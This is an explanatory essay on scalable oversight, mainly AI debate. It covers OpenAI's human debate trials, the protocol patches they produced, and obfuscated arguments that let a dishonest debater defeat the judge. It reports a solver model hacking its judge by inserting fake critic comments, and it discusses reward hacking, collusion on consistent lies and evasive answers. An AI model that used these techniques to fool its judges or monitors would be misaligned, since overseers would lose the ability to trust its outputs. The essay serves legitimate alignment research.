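# Can repeated patching keep pace with weaknesses in scalable oversight protocols?

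## What oversight protocols do and what it means to patch one

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor give correct feedback to a more capable AI system. Developers shape much of a modern system's behaviour by having a judge rate its answers, then training the system to make highly rated answers more likely. This works only while the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it fails once the system produces long proofs, large programs or research reports whose errors the judge would not find.

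Many proposals bring in a second AI system to help the judge, under a fixed set of rules called a protocol. The protocol sets who speaks, in what order, what the judge sees and how the verdict determines the reward. The best-known protocol is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge and are trained to win. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the debaters. Every protocol that researchers have tried so far has shown flaws. When they have changed the rules to fix these flaws, others have often appeared. Whether such repairs can keep pace is an open question.

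Training can turn a small flaw into a large one. If a certain style of argument wins for a false answer on one question in a hundred, each win reinforces the style, and after enough training it may appear in every debate. Training to win is therefore in effect a search for the protocol's remaining flaws. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say they think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

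AI systems have also begun to do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception, and the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could test fixes without relying on fallible human judgment. They give scalable oversight as an example of a task that lacks such benchmarks.

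### Debate as proposed in 2018

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers care about how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. By 2022, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the concern had shifted from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability, and to how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires.

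In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game as a solution. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer of its own choosing, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters can be copies of the same model, which improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

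Their illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. The proposer, the debater who offers an answer, says Alaska. The critic, who attacks it, counters with Bali. The proposer replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the critic answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and much else, with arguments branching at every point, but the debate follows a single path through this tree. If both debaters choose their moves well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can tell who won a game of Go from the final score without understanding the moves. In the usual form of debate, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the debaters narrow their dispute to ever smaller sub-problems, and the judge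 has to rule only on the last one.

Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They hope that, if it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from a rule that the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. Irving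 and colleagues also tested the same debaters and judge without that rule, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

### The PSPACE result and its assumptions

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. They ask which questions q the judge can settle with different kinds of help.

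| Help for the judge | What decides the question | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One system offers an argument x | some x exists that H accepts | NP |
| A proposer offers x, a critic replies with y | some x exists that H accepts whatever y is | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| The two alternate for polynomially many turns | the same pattern, repeated | PSPACE |

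PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in debate gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a large question. The proposer states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the critic points to that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty steps, a range of a billion numbers shrinks to a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that last number is prime.

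The critic in this example has to know which half is false, and for a large enough range that takes an enormous calculation. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. Because of these assumptions, Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

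Real systems meet none of these assumptions, and each unmet assumption allows a different kind of flaw. Debaters can exploit a judge's mistakes. Debaters with limited computing power may face an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the few flawed steps. Imperfect training may cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them then starts lying again and wins.

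### Training with debate and debating at the moment of use

Debate can be used to train a model or to help a judge decide a question with a finished model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) draws this distinction for scalable oversight in general. In training, which is the use the 2018 proposal describes, the judge's verdicts become rewards that change the model, and the finished model can then answer questions without a debate. In the other use, two copies of a finished model argue over a question, and the judge reads the exchange before deciding.

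The damage a flaw does depends on whether the models are fixed or being trained. If they are fixed, a trick that fools the judge on 3% of questions makes about 3% of the verdicts wrong. In training, the trick may start at 3% but can grow more common. Many of the published experiments used fixed models, partly because training is expensive, and measured how often the judge was right. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led some of this work, said that debate had been shown to make the supervisor more accurate, while the aim was to train more accurate models. A patch that passes a test with fixed models may still fail in training.

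### Consultancy, the usual comparison

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing whether an opponent helps. In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge and is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. The researchers designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, that method teaches a model to sound truthful, and consultancy makes the resulting dishonesty explicit. In their experiment, people played the experts, and the judges answered questions about a story they could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

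The ten-point gap is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that it may show only that hearing both sides beats hearing the wrong side half the time. They prefer to measure how much a system gains by arguing for the truth:

score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. The two need not add up to one, because they come from different conversations. If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29, so the system scores higher by being honest. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than giving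 the judge no help. The score difference is the more relevant number for a protocol that will set rewards, since training pushes a model towards whatever gets more reward.

### Reward hacking and judge hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it is rewarded when it sees no mess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. It also gives the example of language models that learn to write long explanations when the reward signal treats length as a mark of quality.

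Exploiting a judge's errors is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge and no opponent. The solver began adding comments to its solutions that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could see that share fall because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of training. Without known answers, they would have seen only the rising reward.

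An opponent should make such tricks harder, because it earns reward by exposing them. When Michael was asked in *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether training to win would teach models to manipulate, he answered that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation and on the judge to enforce rules of good faith. But the opponent's reward comes from the same fallible judge. The opponent may learn to expose errors or to use tricks of its own, and either is rewarded if it convinces the judge.

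### Patches and the course of a cycle

A patch is a change that researchers make to a protocol, its judge or its training to remove a flaw they have observed. In the digit experiment, the lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not refute "8" by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. An obvious patch would be to let debaters reveal dark pixels too.

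Other patches make matters worse. Irving and colleagues worried about training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible, and considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But the judge cannot independently test whether they are honest, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. The debaters could collude on consistent lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

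In a find-and-fix cycle, researchers run the protocol, compare its verdicts with answers from a more reliable source, look for the cause of the errors, change something and run the protocol again. OpenAI worked this way in late 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues recount in *Writeup*. Bowman and colleagues turned the procedure into a research design with two loops. In the inner loop, people without expertise use a protocol to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, until they believe they have succeeded. Experts then check the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol and start again. They want a protocol that works on the first attempt without expert checks, because experts will eventually be unable to check some systems. Patching depends on a reliable source of answers that will be missing where oversight matters most, so the repairs have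 to be good enough while that source is still available.

Such a cycle can take three courses, and these are the yardstick for the cases from 2019 to 2026.

Each new flaw may take more effort to find and reduce accuracy less than the one before, until the remaining flaws are tolerable. Low-stakes work, in which a few errors do little harm, would reach that point sooner.

New flaws may instead replace old ones at the same rate. The judge stops falling for one trick, training produces another that works about as well, and accuracy is no better after ten patches than after two. This is likely when each patch removes a symptom, such as a particular turn of phrase, but leaves the weakness in the judge that made the symptom effective.

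Or one flaw may block further progress. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that they had fixed a series of problems and then encountered obfuscated arguments, which they did not know how to fix. Such a flaw can appear after several successful patches, so early success is a poor guide to whether one will appear later.

Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, seems to expect patching to help for a time. According to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) summary of an interview that November, better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

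The number of flaws that come to light depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system is selected or trained to score well with the judge. A protocol may look sound after a patch merely because nobody has optimised a system against it since. Finding fewer flaws counts as progress only if the pressure after the patch was at least as great as before.

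## Debates between people at OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving began testing debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The debaters, who stood in for highly capable AI systems, understood physics well, and the judges knew little about it. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer with any argument that might work. Barnes and colleagues compare the underlying problem to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards laziness and error. If a set of rules rewarded a human expert for honesty, similar rules might do the same for an AI system in training.

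The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a firm grasp of concepts. The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They dropped one about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain the odd behaviour shown in videos. Other questions caused trouble because the team found, while preparing the dishonest case, that they were vague enough to make the "wrong" answer reasonable.

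At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with how well they did unaided, or after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan after debates kept failing even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A small statistical gain would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage, so the team set a stricter goal. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage.

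### The research loop

By the end of 2019 the team had settled on a loop of five steps:

1. Run debates and see whether they work.
2. If they work reliably, try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, hostile testers or a bounty.
3. If they fail, identify the problem and state it sharply, with practical examples or a theoretical account.
4. Design a new rule that deals with the problem and does not obviously create others.
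5. Fit the new rule into the full set, in a form that people can actually use.

Barnes and colleagues defined positive and negative results in advance. A positive result would be a form of debate that worked on the hardest questions and against the most devious strategies anyone could find. They conceded that this would leave doubt about whether it would work with debaters more skilled than any person. A negative result would ideally be a precisely stated problem showing that debate cannot work for some class of questions, but a single question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won would also count.

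Barnes later told Filan (2021), in a podcast interview, that changing the rules was a way to separate problems that depended on particular rules from deep problems, which would remain after every change. The particular rules, she said, hardly mattered. Barnes also said that she and Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because people could play it, and because they expected it to share its weaknesses with a related method of Christiano's, in which a model learns to imitate a person helped by earlier models.

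### Evasive debaters and structured rounds

Barnes and Christiano list seven flaws in the rules, with a patch for each. The first problem the team encountered was evasiveness. In one free-text debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so they pretended not to understand the question and asked one of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with.

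Barnes argued in the interview that a more careful reader would not have solved this. When two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the patch used their knowledge to decide where the debate went next. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims, then objected to parts of the other's argument. Each could concede or challenge an objection, and one challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The debate narrowed until nothing was in dispute or it reached a limit on rounds. The judge then ruled on the last, narrow dispute, and that ruling settled the whole debate. Both debaters wrote at the same time because a debater who set the framework for a problem had gained an advantage.

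Narrowing the debate to one claim gave the dishonest debater a new way to mislead, by making claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one claim to pursue and could find no fault with any of them individually. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could choose this question for the next round and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

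Rounds built from claims also needed a standard for when a claim is true. "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, since France has no king. The next patch had the judge choose the better of two answers to a question instead of ruling on whether a claim was true. A debater who was unsure could then give a cautious answer and beat an overconfident one. But what makes an answer "better" depends partly on what the judge cares about. Barnes described student debating contests in which teams argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them. She saw no good way to ban such appeals, since people will also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do.

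### The floating iceberg and cross-examination

The structured rounds also made ambiguity a bigger problem. A debater had 250 characters for a whole argument, and the judge saw each piece with little of its context. The team's best example was a puzzle about what happens to the water level in a full bath when a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside it melts.

neorich, in *Icebergs in baths*, a question on a physics forum, gives the book's answer, which is that the bath stays exactly full. Moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg and popping it would not change the weight, so the iceberg would displace as much water as before. What remains is an ordinary iceberg, which melts into just the amount of water it displaced. neorich was not persuaded and argued that the level should fall slightly, because the air in the bubble weighs something too. That argument takes "weight" to mean mass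 times gravity. What presses on the water is weight less the lift from the surrounding air, and this lift cancels the weight of the air in the bubble. Barnes and colleagues mention this double meaning of "weight" among several that could decide a debate about the puzzle.

In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. The argument has two steps, and "the iceberg" can mean two things.

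| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air together | False, the total stays the same | Would follow |
| The ice alone | True, more of the ice is under water | Does not follow, since the extra ice only takes the place of the lost air |

Neither meaning makes both steps sound, but the dishonest debater could answer an attack on the first step by claiming to have meant the ice alone, and an attack on the second by claiming to have meant the ice and the air. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this worked only some of the time within the character limit. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because the honest debater inevitably did so too.

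Barnes first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can foresee every challenge. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. This idea became cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, perhaps ten times, and quote any of its answers to the judge.

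In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy does not know which step is being challenged, so it cannot choose the meaning that would defend that step. If it says only the ice, the honest debater challenges the second step. If it says both, the honest debater challenges the first, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two conflicting answers.

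The copy might also refuse to answer or object to the question. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and quote the refusal as a sign of bad faith. They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

### Why cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Debate without cross-examination cannot get beyond it, because a computer could work out which side wins by trying every possible debate in turn, storing only one transcript at a time. NEXP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and computer scientists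 believe it is larger.

Barnes and colleagues explain the difference with a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose state, meaning everything in the machine's memory at one moment, is too long to fit in the transcript. The dishonest debater claims a false final state. The honest debater wants to keep halving the computation until a single faulty step is left, as the critic does when counting primes. Halving works for primes because each claim is a short number, but in this computation any description short enough for the judge fits a vast number of exact states. Some of those states follow correctly from the start and others lead correctly to the false ending, but none does both. The dishonest debater can therefore claim to have meant whichever kind makes the half under attack correct, as with "the iceberg".

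With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state of the computation. The copy was saved before the debate moved into either half, so its answers cannot depend on which half was chosen. The answers it would most often give therefore form one complete record of the computation. That record ends in a false state, so it must contain a faulty step. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so the honest debater can predict the saved copy's answers and keep halving the record until only the faulty step is left. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks the saved copy about it and shows the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination can therefore hold a debater to an exponentially long proof that nobody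 writes out.

The 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extends the approach of the 2018 theorem to oversight proposals in general, ranking them by the largest class of problems they are known to settle under optimal play. A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, puts debate with cross-examination at NEXP. One commenter on the earlier post objected that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, the class that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If so, no trained system would play optimally, and an argument about optimal play would not show that the trained system is safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as engineers place more trust in a learning algorithm that provably converges under ideal conditions. The objection is serious for cross-examination because the proof needs an honest debater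 who can find one faulty step in an exponentially long record. When Filan raised a similar point, Barnes called the assumption of unlimited computing power totally unreasonable and said it had come to worry her more.

Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its answers agree with those of its own saved copies but remain unpredictable to its opponent, another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move, but cannot privately agree on one. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the teams chose, at least one team could do better by switching. Debates between people could not show whether this would matter in training.

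Later theorists used the same name for a simpler method that needs no saved copies. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes out an entire computation, the critic points to one error and the judge checks only that spot. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which give the location of the alleged error, the claimed result there and its two inputs. For a million operations, this is about 23 bits. The debaters in this proof again have unlimited computing power.

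The UK government's AI Security Institute lists the original form among debate protocols that are all "insufficient in at least some way". Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes the open problem of how to bring cross-examination back into newer protocols.

### Paying to choose, and scoring uncertain answers

Someone still had to choose which dispute to pursue in each round. If the rules let a random debater choose, the dishonest one could return to the same question whenever picked, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could decide. Barnes considered a forced draw as bad as a dishonest win, because a method that usually ends in draws is useless.

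Under Barnes and Christiano's patch, both debaters say after each round whether they will give up a little of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. For example, if each choice takes away one point and exposing an error earns twenty, an honest debater who can reach the error in five choices gains fifteen points overall, while a dishonest debater with no error to find loses a point with each choice. The patch depends on the honest debater knowing where the error is.

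Letting debaters give uncertain answers created a scoring problem. Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98% of cases the claim turns out true and the dishonest answer looks better, so a debater trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

They replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating its real probability. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to what turned out to be the case. The dishonest debater's average lead in this example is

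0.98 × ln(0.9999 / 0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ 0.020 − 0.106 = −0.086

The exaggeration still wins 98 times in 100, but by only about 0.02 per win. When the claim is false, it loses by about 5.3, enough to cancel the gains from more than 260 wins.

Letting debaters answer with probabilities led to the last flaw on the list, which arises when answers depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure that A and B cannot both be true but does not know which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% looks reasonable, but a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. The patch makes each answer conditional on the opponent's earlier ones. The honest debater can now say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance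 of being true if A is, so the chance of both is zero.

### Making the rules work with people

Other repairs changed the experiment itself. Workers recruited through the online service Positly often judged carelessly, so the team gave candidates a short test. The team accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept out people who knew too much physics to stand in for a weaker judge.

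Some debates turned into arguments about what the puzzle meant, so the team introduced a "question-definer" to rule on the wording. This person knew no more physics than the judges and ruled without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

Cross-examination was harder to arrange, since nobody can save a copy of a person. One solution was backtracking. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debate returned to the point where the disputed term first appeared, and the questioner could make different choices from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever.

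The alternative was to have debaters play in teams. In the 2019 report's version, which the researchers had not yet tried, a debater who suspected an opponent of shifting a meaning could issue a challenge. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would then answer the same question. The challenger's partner would guess which of the two answers came from the opponent's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate for the challenger. A reader pointed out in the comments that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so anyone with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should issue a challenge at once. In the 2020 report's simpler version, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the questions about it, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

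### How much the team measured

Neither report gives the share of correct verdicts before or after any patch, so there is no record of whether the debates reached the 90% target. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", citing several worked examples. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. She told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she also called fiddling around.

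The team did prepare a harder test. In August 2020, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics and deception and who believed some dishonest strategy should win. They would face honest debaters the team had trained, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. If the rules held up, Barnes planned to recruit more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The report that followed in December includes thanks to people who took part in many debates, but it does not give the dishonest side's win rate.

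The case for these patches therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how they work. That reasoning is fairly strong for cross-examination, which removes the advantage of shifting the meaning of any word. But a few people practising for some months test a set of rules far less than training AI debaters would, and even they found the obfuscated argument, a strategy that none of the seven patches could stop.

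## The flaw that stopped the cycle: obfuscated arguments

Debate relies on the critic knowing which of the proposer's steps is wrong. With an obfuscated argument, both debaters can tell that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The proposer has put the argument together without finding out which of its steps hold.

The earlier patches don't help. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes the meaning of a word, but here the proposer can be clear and consistent, and a saved copy will give the same answers. Making debaters give up points to choose where the debate goes makes things worse for the critic. If the critic loses one point per choice and earns twenty for exposing an error, an argument twenty choices deep would lose them twenty points for roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning them back.

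Irving and others had pointed out years before that playing a debate optimally might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do it for every physics question they had studied.

### Building an obfuscated argument

The clearest version uses formal logic. Suppose the proposer has to defend a false statement F. The proposer picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. The critic has an even chance of guessing which claim is false.

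The proposer then defends each claim in turn. To defend a claim X, the proposer picks another unsettled statement B and offers "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". Together, these also prove X. If X is true, both are true, because an implication with a true conclusion cannot be false. If X is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false.

After two rounds there are four claims. The proposer has used B to defend "A" and C to defend "A implies F":

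| What happens to be the case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row is equally likely, so each claim has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After d rounds there are 2ᵈ final claims, of which exactly one is false. At a depth of 20 that makes 1,048,576 claims, and 1,000 random checks would find the false one with probability

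1,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.1%

The proposer needs the odd-looking second kind of split to keep the number of errors down. If it used only the simple split, "B" and "B implies X", even a true X would get a false supporting claim half the time. False claims would grow to about a third of the total, and ten random checks would find at least one of them 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano's recipe is looser in ordinary language. The proposer looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that falsely assuming it helps to prove the answer. The proposer then argues for that claim in the same way, and so on. Either the proposer soon ends up defending something true, or the argument accumulates many relevant false assumptions,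 which make it easy to derive a false conclusion.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly establish that such a number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. In September 2026, Weis (2026) reported in *RSA-896* that a number of 896 binary digits had been factored with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026) wrote in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048 was still out of reach of non-quantum computers.

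The question for debate is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The dishonest debater says no and picks a number X such that a factor is about as likely to lie below it as above it. They argue that there is no factor below X and none above X, so there is none. At least one of these claims is false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could keep splitting the range and find a factor after about a thousand splits. Since they cannot factor the number, they cannot reliably tell which half contains a factor.

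The honest debater can also argue that a standard test shows the number is not prime, and that a proof shows the test is always right. The proof has two steps, a lemma and a demonstration that the test's correctness follows from it. But the dishonest debater can reply that one of these steps must be wrong, without knowing which. Each side now has a two-step argument and claims that the other's contains an error, but neither can say where the error is.

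Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The opponent should be able to find a mistake in the proof if there is one, so failing to find one is evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failing to find a factor of a 2,048-digit binary number is no evidence that it has none. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a search known to be hard. The problem is serious when the honest debater cannot explain this kind of difference to the judge.

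### How a sound argument comes to look the same

Distrusting every long argument with an alleged flaw would protect a judge from obfuscation, but it would also make the judge reject honest arguments. Honest proposers need long arguments too, and a dishonest critic can make the same allegation against those arguments.

| | False conclusion, obfuscated argument | True conclusion, sound long argument |
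|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Each step is very likely right, so trust the conclusion | The same |
| Critic | There is a flaw somewhere, but I cannot find it | The same |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Only the last row differs, and by very little. At a depth of 20, a judge who checks 1,000 steps and finds them all correct should raise the odds that the argument is sound by a factor of about 1.001.

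The judge therefore needs a policy for long arguments in which nobody has located an error. Accepting them makes the protocol unsound, because dishonest players can then win when they are wrong, and rejecting them makes it incomplete, because honest players can then fail to win when they are right. Calling a draw is little better, since Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force one.

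*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a debate in which the proposer splits each claim into q parts over d rounds. A critic who picks parts at random catches the flaw once in qᵈ debates. With two parts and twenty rounds, the critic would be rewarded for exposing the error about once in a million debates. In nearly all the others, the dishonest argument would go unpenalized, so training would not discourage it.

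### What the physics debates showed

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest arguments for three of their physics puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree, with the answer at the top and supporting answers branching below. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every node. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the flaw.

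For comparison, the researchers laid out parts of two honest arguments, which were hardly more manageable. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters disagreed most over a final claim to which one gave a probability of nearly 100% and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on such claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

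The logarithmic scoring rule from the earlier patches explains a figure like that. If "nearly 100%" means 99.9%, the honest debater gains ln(0.999 / 0.96) ≈ 0.04 when the claim is true and loses ln(0.04 / 0.001) ≈ 3.7 when it is false. The debater gains on average only if the judge is more than 98.9% sure of the claim. Yet a 4% doubt matters in a long argument, because if 30 steps each had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only 29% of the time.

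The other honest argument, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a final claim. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the nodes, because nobody had thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including the lift from the surrounding air.

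These examples make a plausible case, but they are a few hand-built trees. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had come up with a number of such arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone could get good at making them with practice. When a reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The same reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball-on-a-string tree were the ones anyone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false and spread their doubt evenly over the parts. Another physicist might have seen the error at once.

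A systematic test with people could also understate the risk. The reply added that trained models might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it, so a failure by human debaters would be weak evidence of safety. Obfuscation emerged without anyone setting out to study it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may tend towards it in some settings. That inference rests on the same small set of physics debates.

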